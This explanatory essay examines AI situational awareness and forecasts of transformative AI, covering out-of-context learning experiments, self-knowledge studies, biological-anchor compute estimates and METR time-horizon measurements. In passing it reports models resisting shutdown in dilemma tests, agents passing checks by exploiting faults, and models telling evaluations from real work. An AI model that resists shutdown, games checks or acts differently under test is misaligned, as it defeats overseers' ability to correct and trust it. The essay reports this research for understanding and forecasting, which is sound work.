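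A harder version left out the chatbot's name and mentioned only Latent, the invented company behind it. The model had to combine two statements from separate documents, that Latent released Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best average score was 9%, although with one wording GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

Web pages about AI are often wrong or out of date, so Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could learn which sources to trust. They had two fictitious news outlets give conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and showed GPT-3 which description was right for 40 of them. They then asked the model what each of the other 20 did. When one outlet had been right three times out of four, the model's answers matched that outlet's descriptions 92% of the time. The experiment tested only recall, which was the easier skill.

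The other experiment added a reward. They asked a small model, LLaMA-7B, for film reviews and scored each reply *y* as

reward(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 × german(*y*)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and german is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and addressed the model as Pangolin. Models that had read about Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models that had read everything except the documents about Pangolin wrote ever more cheerful reviews, never tried German, and levelled off at about 0.95. So a fact in the training text can lead a model to a reward that it would not have found by trial and error.

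These tasks were small, and the models could already do them. The prompt always named the chatbot or its maker, so no model had to work out for itself that it *was* Pangolin. The experiments show that facts from training documents can change a model's behaviour once something connects those facts with the model. In everyday use, a system prompt that opens with a product's name makes that connection.

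### Describing a habit acquired in training

Berglund's models went from a description to a behaviour. Later researchers tried the reverse, training a behaviour into a model and asking it for the description. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to prefer a gamble on a large prize to a smaller certain one, and another to write code with security holes. The training changed a single layer of each network, and none of the examples described the habit. When asked whether it preferred risk or safety, the first model gave answers that fitted its habit 100% of the time. The second model's answers about whether its code was secure fitted 85% of the time. In a third task, in which a model tries to make somebody say a secret word, the answers fitted 56% of the time for one word and 66% for another.

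Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of this by adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. The set that worked for risk had almost no effect on answers about code, and vice versa. They suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for separate subjects and lack any unified awareness. In Cotra's terms, such a model would have memorised two sums without learning the rule for addition. The test may also overstate the models' self-awareness. Training a model to favour risk when it chooses between lotteries could also make it more likely to produce the word "risk", and it would then describe itself correctly without using any knowledge of itself.

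Other results are mixed on whether models can describe what training has taught them. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned into harmful behaviour rate themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings fall again when further training corrects the behaviour. But *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) suggests that a model can learn to follow a rule while getting worse at stating it. Training models to avoid certain ingredients raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but their score for listing the restriction when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

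The broadest test so far supports Evans's doubt about what post-training rewards. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often a dozen models (counting versions with and without extra reasoning) did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself gave 0.28, and the *other* models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour better still, at 0.35. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and the newest ones were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

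Training may reward models for knowing what AI assistants are like in general. An assistant can tell a user that it may make mistakes without knowing anything specific about itself, because this is true of all assistants. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for facts that affect the work, such as which tools are available, and weak for facts about a model's own character. There are signs that developers could train models to know more about their own character if they wanted to. Evans said on AXRP that his group found untrained models very bad at predicting their own behavior, then trained pairs of models on a few thousand examples of one model's answers. According to Miller and Rajakumar, a model trained this way predicted its own behavior much better than other models did, though only in simple situations.

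### A scientist with no idea of itself

ArtirKel, the blogger who could imagine an AI scientist with no concept of itself, doubted that ordinary training rewards self-knowledge enough to produce it. After Cotra replied to him on 80,000 Hours, he wrote a longer answer on his blog, Nintil. He distinguished general knowledge of the world, including how language models work and how people react to them, from a model's knowledge that it is itself part of that world, running on particular servers, with copies elsewhere. He granted that GPT-4 had plenty of the first kind, but thought Cotra's examples showed nothing more.

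ArtirKel illustrates the difference with an imaginary assistant called Chad, which helps someone build a cheap rocket. Chad suggests former SpaceX engineers to contact, does rough calculations, proposes factory sites and potential investors, and learns from each prototype's tests. When the rocket flies, Chad waits for the next request. If such a system is possible without self-awareness, he argues, developers have less reason to keep training until awareness appears. If a model without it delivers 99% of what they want, and adding it would take ten times the effort, they will probably stop.

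Whether 99% is enough depends on the product. It is enough for a chatbot whose user can ask again. But an agent's uncorrected errors compound, as the bookkeeper's did. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through a hundred steps only about 37% of the time, so the last percentage point is worth a lot of money. Chad is also less ignorant than ArtirKel's argument requires. It introduces itself as a language model made by OpenAI and running in an unrestricted mode, and it knows that it cannot design a rocket engine by thought alone. Chad already has most of what an employer would want from the first row of the co-worker yardstick.

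ArtirKel put more weight on another argument, that training doesn't teach a model about things that stay constant. The model is a model throughout its training, so no example depends on that fact, and the model doesn't need to learn it. He allowed for an exception if developers put a model in a simulated world that contained the model's running code and sometimes deleted its files.

This is a good argument about base models, and it fits the doubt about text prediction above. It is much less convincing for agents, because their tools, their permissions, the date, the person giving orders, and whether a mistake can be undone all vary. By ArtirKel's own principle, training across such differences should teach a model to keep track of them. It might still never teach the model that it is a network on a server, which is the fact he cared about most. Understanding a situation as well as a co-worker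 does depends more on the facts that vary, so his objection weakens predictions that models will scheme more than it weakens forecasts that they will meet the co-worker standard.

He wrote that neither he nor Cotra had a conclusive argument. He offered to bet against Ngo's forecast of human-level situational awareness by the end of 2025 if he and Ngo could agree on how to judge it.

### What a company would lose by withholding the knowledge

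Cotra thought developers could build ArtirKel's scientist by withholding certain knowledge, but that this was not the easiest path. Tice and colleagues have since tried something close to the first step. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. The filtered model scored about as well on standard tests of ability, so removing a tenth of the training text seems to do little harm to a small model's general knowledge.

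They did not test how well either model knew itself or worked as an agent, which is where a company would expect the filtered model to do worse. An agent that doesn't know it is software may promise to visit a customer's office. If it can't tell its user from a stranger who has written to its user, it may follow the stranger's instructions. The developer could add rules for these cases, but a long enough list would amount to telling the model what it is. The filtered model would also regain much of the missing knowledge once a company gave it a system prompt and trained it to be an assistant.

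The loss may come with a safety benefit. Tice and colleagues gave their models dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, resist being shut down. The ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered data chose it 31% of the time. But adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, without removing anything, cut the figure to 9%. On this evidence, a company that wanted safer behaviour would have little reason to keep its models ignorant.

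Developers could withhold some other facts with much less harm to a model's usefulness. A customer gains nothing if a model has read the source code of a safety test, so a developer can filter published tests out of the training data with hardly any effect on the product. The general skill of recognising a test is harder to remove. A coding agent has to tell a scratch database from a live one, and it may use the same clues to tell an evaluation from real work.

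A more radical alternative is to give up on agents. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes AI that has general intelligence but no goals of its own. Such a system would need to know far less about tools, permissions and colleagues, and ArtirKel's scientist might resemble it. The company that built it would have to leave the agent market to its competitors.

### What the revenue pays for

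That market has grown very fast. By Anthropic's own figures, its annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $1 billion in early 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, Anthropic takes less than a day to bring in the $100 million that Cotra thought GPT-4 had cost to train. Running the models for customers uses up a good part of this revenue, but companies with such sales can still pay for chips, data centres, and engineers who build the tools, memory and training exercises that agents need.

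Their customers are also trying agents, but have seen less benefit. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. This may be because agents still lack the knowledge of a particular workplace that makes a colleague useful, because firms are slow to reorganise their work, or because the gains are too small to find in the accounts. The survey figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

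All this is good evidence that companies will put more effort into agents that understand their situation. Cotra was right to treat the incentive as a reason to expect faster progress, but we can't use it to predict a date, because nobody knows how much another billion dollars would improve models' awareness. Drug companies have had an enormous incentive to cure Alzheimer's disease for decades and still haven't found a cure. Some of the revenue may not depend on better awareness, since a programmer will pay for a model that writes excellent code on request even if it can't identify the programmer's co-workers.

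## How growth in computing power is turned into a date

Companies spend revenue on chips, which are much easier to count than incentives. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to use computing power to forecast a year. TAI stands for transformative AI. She called a single model transformative if many copies of it running together would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She counted computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

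### Estimating the requirement from the brain

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra started there. Her central estimate was that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, to allow for how crude network designs still were in 2020. The seconds are *subjective*: one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second, which for reading is three or four words. For her main estimates she then multiplied three quantities:

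training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

*F* is the number of operations per subjective second, about 10¹⁶. The bracket is the number of training examples, which grows with *P*, the number of adjustable numbers in the network. She put *P* at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. *K* is a constant and α is about 0.8, so a network twice the size needs about 74% more examples. *H*, the *effective horizon length*, is how much experience the model must process before its developers can tell whether an adjustment made it better or worse.

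Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. For a model that answers customer-service calls, she expected *H* to be much shorter than a call, because one can usually judge a reply without waiting for the conversation to end. But a transformative model may need abilities that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, such as learning a complicated new skill over several months. Each training example might then have to last for months.

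She divided the range of horizons into three and added three other comparisons with biology. Each percentage in the table is her probability that the comparison gives roughly the smallest amount of computation that would work with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
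| Short horizon | A brain-like network, with examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and examples lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, with examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network, with examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
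| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, 10¹⁵ operations a second over 10⁹ seconds gives 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because neural networks already needed far more data than children do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations a second, assuming that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

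She was sceptical of the genome anchor because the same reasoning implied that a developer could train a model to pick up new video games within a few subjective minutes for about $2.25 million, and nobody had done it despite various attempts.

Cotra applied a similar test to the lowest compute requirements. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million to train. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have built one already, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

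The medians still span thirteen powers of ten, and Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She said someone could reasonably put "none of these" at 25% instead of 10%, but she did not see how anyone would defend 50%.

### From a requirement to a year

Cotra turned these amounts into dates by projecting three trends, which are summarised in *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 document by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In these projections, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years.

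Cotra could then calculate, for each year, the probability that the requirement was within reach. According to Epoch AI, this was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded her median to 2050. When Wiblin interviewed her in 2023, he gave the date as 2036, fourteen years earlier. The report's median was thirty years away in 2020, outside the range of ten to twenty years.

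One of her later estimates does fall inside the range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that by 2022 she had shortened her timeline to 2040, then eighteen years away.

With single numbers in place of the probability distributions, the method fits on one line:

years = log(required compute / current compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

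GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose a transformative model would take 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods of that year, or 50,000 times as much. If the computation available grows 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 12 years to reach that level, which is the logarithm of 50,000 (4.7) divided by the logarithm of 2.5 (0.4). The table repeats the calculation for faster growth and a higher requirement, both chosen only as illustrations.

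| Growth per year | Wait if the requirement is 10³⁰ | Wait if the requirement is 10³³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 12 years | 19 years |
| 5× | 7 years | 11 years |
| 15× (5× the computation, used 3× as efficiently) | 4 years | 6.5 years |

Growth of 2.5 times a year is close to what Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, which combines yearly factors of 1.32 for price, 1.41 for spending and about 1.3 for efficiency. At that rate, both requirements would be met in ten to twenty years. At 5 times a year, only the higher requirement takes that long, and at 15 times neither does. Faster growth also reduces the effect of an error in the requirement. Raising the requirement a thousandfold adds seven and a half years at the slowest rate but only two and a half at the fastest.

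### How fast computing power and efficiency have grown

Events have tested the forecast's growth rates. Astral Codex Ten reports a comparison that John Crox made in 2025, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections from companies' plans. The computation in a frontier training run was growing 3.6-fold a year and its efficiency threefold, which together make 10.7-fold annual growth in *effective compute*. Astral Codex Ten gives the corresponding forecast as 3.6-fold a year. That is higher than the 2.5 above because the lower figure applies only after 2025, when Cotra expected a rapid build-up to have ended.

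Cotra's forecasts for spending and prices were fairly close. She didn't account for companies training each model for longer, which was a smaller factor. Her large error was in efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it improved by 200% a year.

Estimates of the growth in raw computation also depend on the period measured. In its 2022 summary, Epoch AI estimated that computation had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, or nearly sevenfold a year. It also warned that OpenAI's earlier estimate of the trend was too high, and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published that estimate.

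The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the date. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, assumes the methods of 2020, so a comparison with GPT-4 has to adjust for three years of improvement in methods. With her efficiency trend and total growth of 2.5× a year, the wait from GPT-4 is about 22 years, ending in 2045. With efficiency tripling every year and total growth of 10.7× a year, the wait is seven and a half years, ending in late 2030. Crox got a similar answer by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a more elaborate version in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

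The efficiency figure is also the hardest to measure. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on recognising objects in photographs. By 2019, the best method could match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, with about 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. An older survey of six other fields suggested rates from 1.3× to 1.9×. Cotra chose a rate towards the bottom of this range because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative task.

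Astral Codex Ten says later research found that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. So a threefold yearly efficiency gain in training frontier models may not apply to every ability they have. If raw computation grows fivefold a year and the requirement is 10³³, the wait is nine and a half years with efficiency gains of 1.3× a year and six and a half with gains of 3×.

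Two critics had spotted this weakness before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, expected faster progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value for efficiency instead of a range. A range would have given more probability to early dates.

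### How Cotra has revised her forecasts

When Cotra circulated the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux". She has since moved her dates earlier. Two and a half years after the 2023 interview, she told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer. This milestone differs from a transformative model, though she expected physical automation to follow within perhaps a year or two.

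Her short-range forecasts have missed in both directions. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. On 14 January 2026, she made predictions for the rest of that year. She wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that within about a month her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative".

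Her change of dates is clearer than her view of the method. An earlier date could come from keeping the anchors and correcting the growth rates, as Crox did, or just as easily from giving up on comparisons to the brain.

### What it would cost to keep growing

Past growth in computing power doesn't guarantee that it will keep growing as fast, because each step costs more than the last. Cotra had this worry about billion-dollar models in 2023, but companies have since become willing to spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. In Cotra's model, spending on the largest training run rises by only about 41% a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies also use their data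 centres to serve customers and run experiments, but the plans show that a lack of money was not yet limiting growth.

Cost could soon limit growth if growth had to come from more computation alone. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, as Cotra guesses, prices fall as she assumes, and computation grows fivefold a year, a developer reaches 10³⁰ FLOP after seven years, in a single training run that costs about $775 billion. This is more than the four companies' combined budget for 2026 and well over Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP, which is around $300 billion for the United States. If methods also become three times as efficient every year, the developer reaches the equivalent of 10³⁰ FLOP after four years for about $20 billion. If the requirement is 10³³ FLOP, reaching it through computation alone would cost some $236 trillion, roughly twice the world's annual output.

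Electricity sets a similar limit. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A hundred such sites would draw about a fifth of average US electricity use. New chips do more work per watt, but builders also have to get the chips made and connect the sites to the grid. The shortest waits in the table therefore depend on efficiency continuing to improve quickly.

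### Better models from less training compute

Meanwhile, AI capabilities have been improving faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace has stayed roughly steady since it increased.

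GPT-5 set a new high on the index, although it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Part of the explanation may be that, according to Astral Codex Ten, developers began around 2024 to let models do more computation before answering. The formula leaves out this computation because it includes only training compute.

Treating every such gain as an improvement in efficiency would preserve the formula, but efficiency would then be whatever is left to explain once we know the scores, which nobody can project from chip prices and budgets. The formula is most useful as a forecast when developers improve models mainly by training larger ones, as they did when Cotra wrote the report.

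### Whether the requirement means anything

Critics have disputed the requirement since the report appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not trust the anchors and thought a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right to expect AI before the 2050s, but the field had not switched to a new approach by early 2026.

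Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy when it commissioned the work, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism attacked assumptions the report had explicitly not made. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he faulted the method for its many uncertain assumptions and trusted it less than models of how COVID-19 spreads, but still thought it the best available way to estimate a date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set limits on the date. On this reading, if even a crude repetition of evolution would probably work, a developer who can afford that much computation should be able to build transformative AI somehow.

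*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions even this limit. Evolution worked on animals that could develop into humans, but nobody knows how to specify a set of computer programs that certainly contains a general intelligence and that a developer could search efficiently. Without such a set, a developer could use 10⁴¹ FLOP and find nothing.

More recently, commentators have disagreed about whether the report deserves credit for giving a reasonable date once its growth rates are corrected. Astral Codex Ten thinks it largely does, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and keeping only the medium-horizon one hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that estimating the required computing power was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo improved on the model mainly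 by replacing the anchors with his own estimate.

The corrected date of 2030 doesn't settle this. It agrees with what many people in the field now expect, but transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody has observed how much compute it takes. We can roughly check the lowest anchors. If effective compute has kept growing at 10.7× a year since GPT-4, the largest training runs of late 2026 are equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is two hundred times the lifetime anchor's median and a fifth of the short-horizon anchor's. The world has not yet changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which counts against the lifetime anchor, and the next year or two of training runs will test the short-horizon one. The anchors that hold most of Cotra's weight require far more compute than these runs use.

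### How much computation situational awareness needs

None of the anchors is an estimate for situational awareness. To apply the formula to it, we would need to know how much training compute a model needs before it can tell what it is, who is asking and whether the work is real, but no one has measured that amount. If GPT-4's training compute is already enough for a model to learn some of this, the formula gives a wait of zero for that part, however far away transformative AI is.

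The date also depends on factors other than model size. In the experiments with invented chatbots, rewording the training text improved the results without a larger network. A system prompt can give a model facts about its situation without extra training, and no amount of training compute can supply facts that exist only in a customer's records.

Cotra's report gives some reason to expect a useful assistant well before a transformative model. She thought that networks trained on short horizons could probably do much of a personal assistant's work, such as scheduling meetings, booking restaurants and handling routine email. Such an assistant needs to know whose calendar it is managing and which messages it may answer without asking, but it doesn't need the months-long learning that makes the long-horizon anchor require so much compute. A developer might therefore be able to train a model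 with that understanding using a small fraction of 10³⁴ FLOP, though Cotra doesn't estimate the fraction. She treats longer and less routine jobs as a separate problem, since skills learned on short examples might carry over to them only in part.

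## From answering questions to doing a job

In 2023, Cotra thought exam results were leading people to overestimate language models. She told 80,000 Hours that a model could get top marks in a school calculus exam, which most people find hard, and still fail at tasks most people find easy, such as signing up for a web service. Signing up takes about twenty clicks and form fields, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the attempt.

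Much of a colleague's day is made up of sequences like this. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour has little chance to use what it knows about the people it works for, so the co-worker standard requires both self-knowledge and the ability to do long jobs.

### Why easy steps add up to a hard job

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. Cotra's rough figures were 80 or 90% per step for the models of early 2023 and 99.99% for people.

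| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting 20 steps right | Steps until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | about 6,900 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds nine marks out of a hundred on an exam, but it makes the longest sequence of steps an agent can feasibly complete about ten times as long. Once errors are fairly rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. If developers keep cutting the error rate by the same fraction every year, the length of the jobs their agents can do should grow exponentially.

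This model is too simple, because it treats every mistake as final. People make mistakes at work and still finish, because they notice and fix them. If an agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. At 90% accuracy per step, an agent that repairs half its errors completes twenty steps 36% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten does so 82% of the time.

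An agent can catch more of its errors in some kinds of work than in others. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message. An agent that emails a customer the wrong price may not discover the mistake until the customer complains, and it can't take the email back.

The steps in a real job aren't independent either. If an agent misunderstands at the start what its client agreed to, it can carry out every later step perfectly and still produce something useless. It can only notice this kind of mistake if it knows who the work is for and what they would find odd. So understanding its situation helps an agent do long jobs, and the agent also needs that understanding to count as a colleague.

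Two years after Cotra's interview, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reached much the same conclusion. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The paper found that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps, and that they could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

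### How METR measures long tasks

METR's researchers wanted a single scale for models as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the coding agents of 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This is similar to Ngo's scheme of 1-minute and 1-hour AGIs, except that METR measures the horizon on particular tasks, while Ngo relied on his own judgment to set his levels.

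METR's researchers first time people with relevant skills on each task. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid these people extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes original tasks ranging from 66 fragments of a software developer's work, each lasting 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

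They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that many real tasks need greater reliability than that, and METR also publishes the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

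With *h* at 16 hours and *b* at 1, a model would have a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a four-hour task, 50% for a sixteen-hour task and 9% for one that takes a person a month. These numbers are close to those for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in early 2026. The task lengths measure how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model can keep working, and the model may finish a sixteen-hour task much faster than a person would.

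| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
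| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too close to the limit of the test |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which revised its tasks in January 2026. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee explains that the interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available.

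The original study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the January 2026 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that discusses this revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It predicts slower growth once developers spend a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, presumably because they can't keep multiplying that share.

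Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changing the test. After METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old test and 89 days on the new one. Both are much shorter than seven months, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

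On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR tested public models on work relevant to AI research, and had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

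### Extrapolating to a month of work

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. A model with a horizon of that length would complete half of the month-long projects in a test like METR's. To estimate the wait, we count the doublings needed to get from the present horizon to 167 hours and multiply by the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours, it takes about 3.4 doublings.

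| Starting point | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview at 50%: 16 hours | 14 months | 24 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview at 80%: 4 hours | 22 months | 38 months |
| GPT-6 Astra: a 40-hour week | 8 months | 14 months |

Naam gives the 4-hour figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we start from 3.1 hours instead, the waits become 23 and 40 months. At the faster rate, the 16-hour and 40-hour starting points both lead to a month-long horizon in the spring of 2027, counting from each model's release. At 80% success and the slower rate, the month-long horizon arrives in 2029.

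We shouldn't put much trust in any of these dates. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the November tests are estimates too. METR also called any value above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier tasks, so the 16 hours for Mythos Preview is the limit of what those tasks could measure, not a firm measurement of the model. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.7 doublings above the lower end, or fifteen months of progress at the faster rate.

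The scores also depend on how evaluators count cheating. An agent can sometimes pass an automatic check by exploiting a fault in it instead of doing the work, and METR removed or changed some tasks in January partly because they made this easy. Suppose a model solves five of ten long tasks legitimately, cheats on two and fails three. Its success rate is 50% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 63% if they exclude those two runs. When a test has so few long tasks, this choice can shift the horizon considerably.

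The tasks are also tidier than real work, which is a more basic problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes through the differences that METR itself lists. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgements. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

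That goes too far. METR's *Featured Research* includes an analysis of nine benchmarks in other fields, from mathematics and computer use to self-driving, which found growth broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling. The horizon seems to track a general improvement in what models can do. Witkin's criticism is much stronger against the idea that a model with a month-long horizon can do a month of office work. Lee points out that real workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

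### What an employee learns after the first day

The people whose work METR times are also new to the task. They have general programming skills, but someone who knew the field could often finish much faster. Naam writes that METR understood this and that the gap was estimated at up to tenfold. At that extreme, an insider would finish a sixteen-hour task in 1.6 hours. METR is comparing the model with a capable person on their first day, while an employer usually wants to know how it compares with someone who has worked there for a year.

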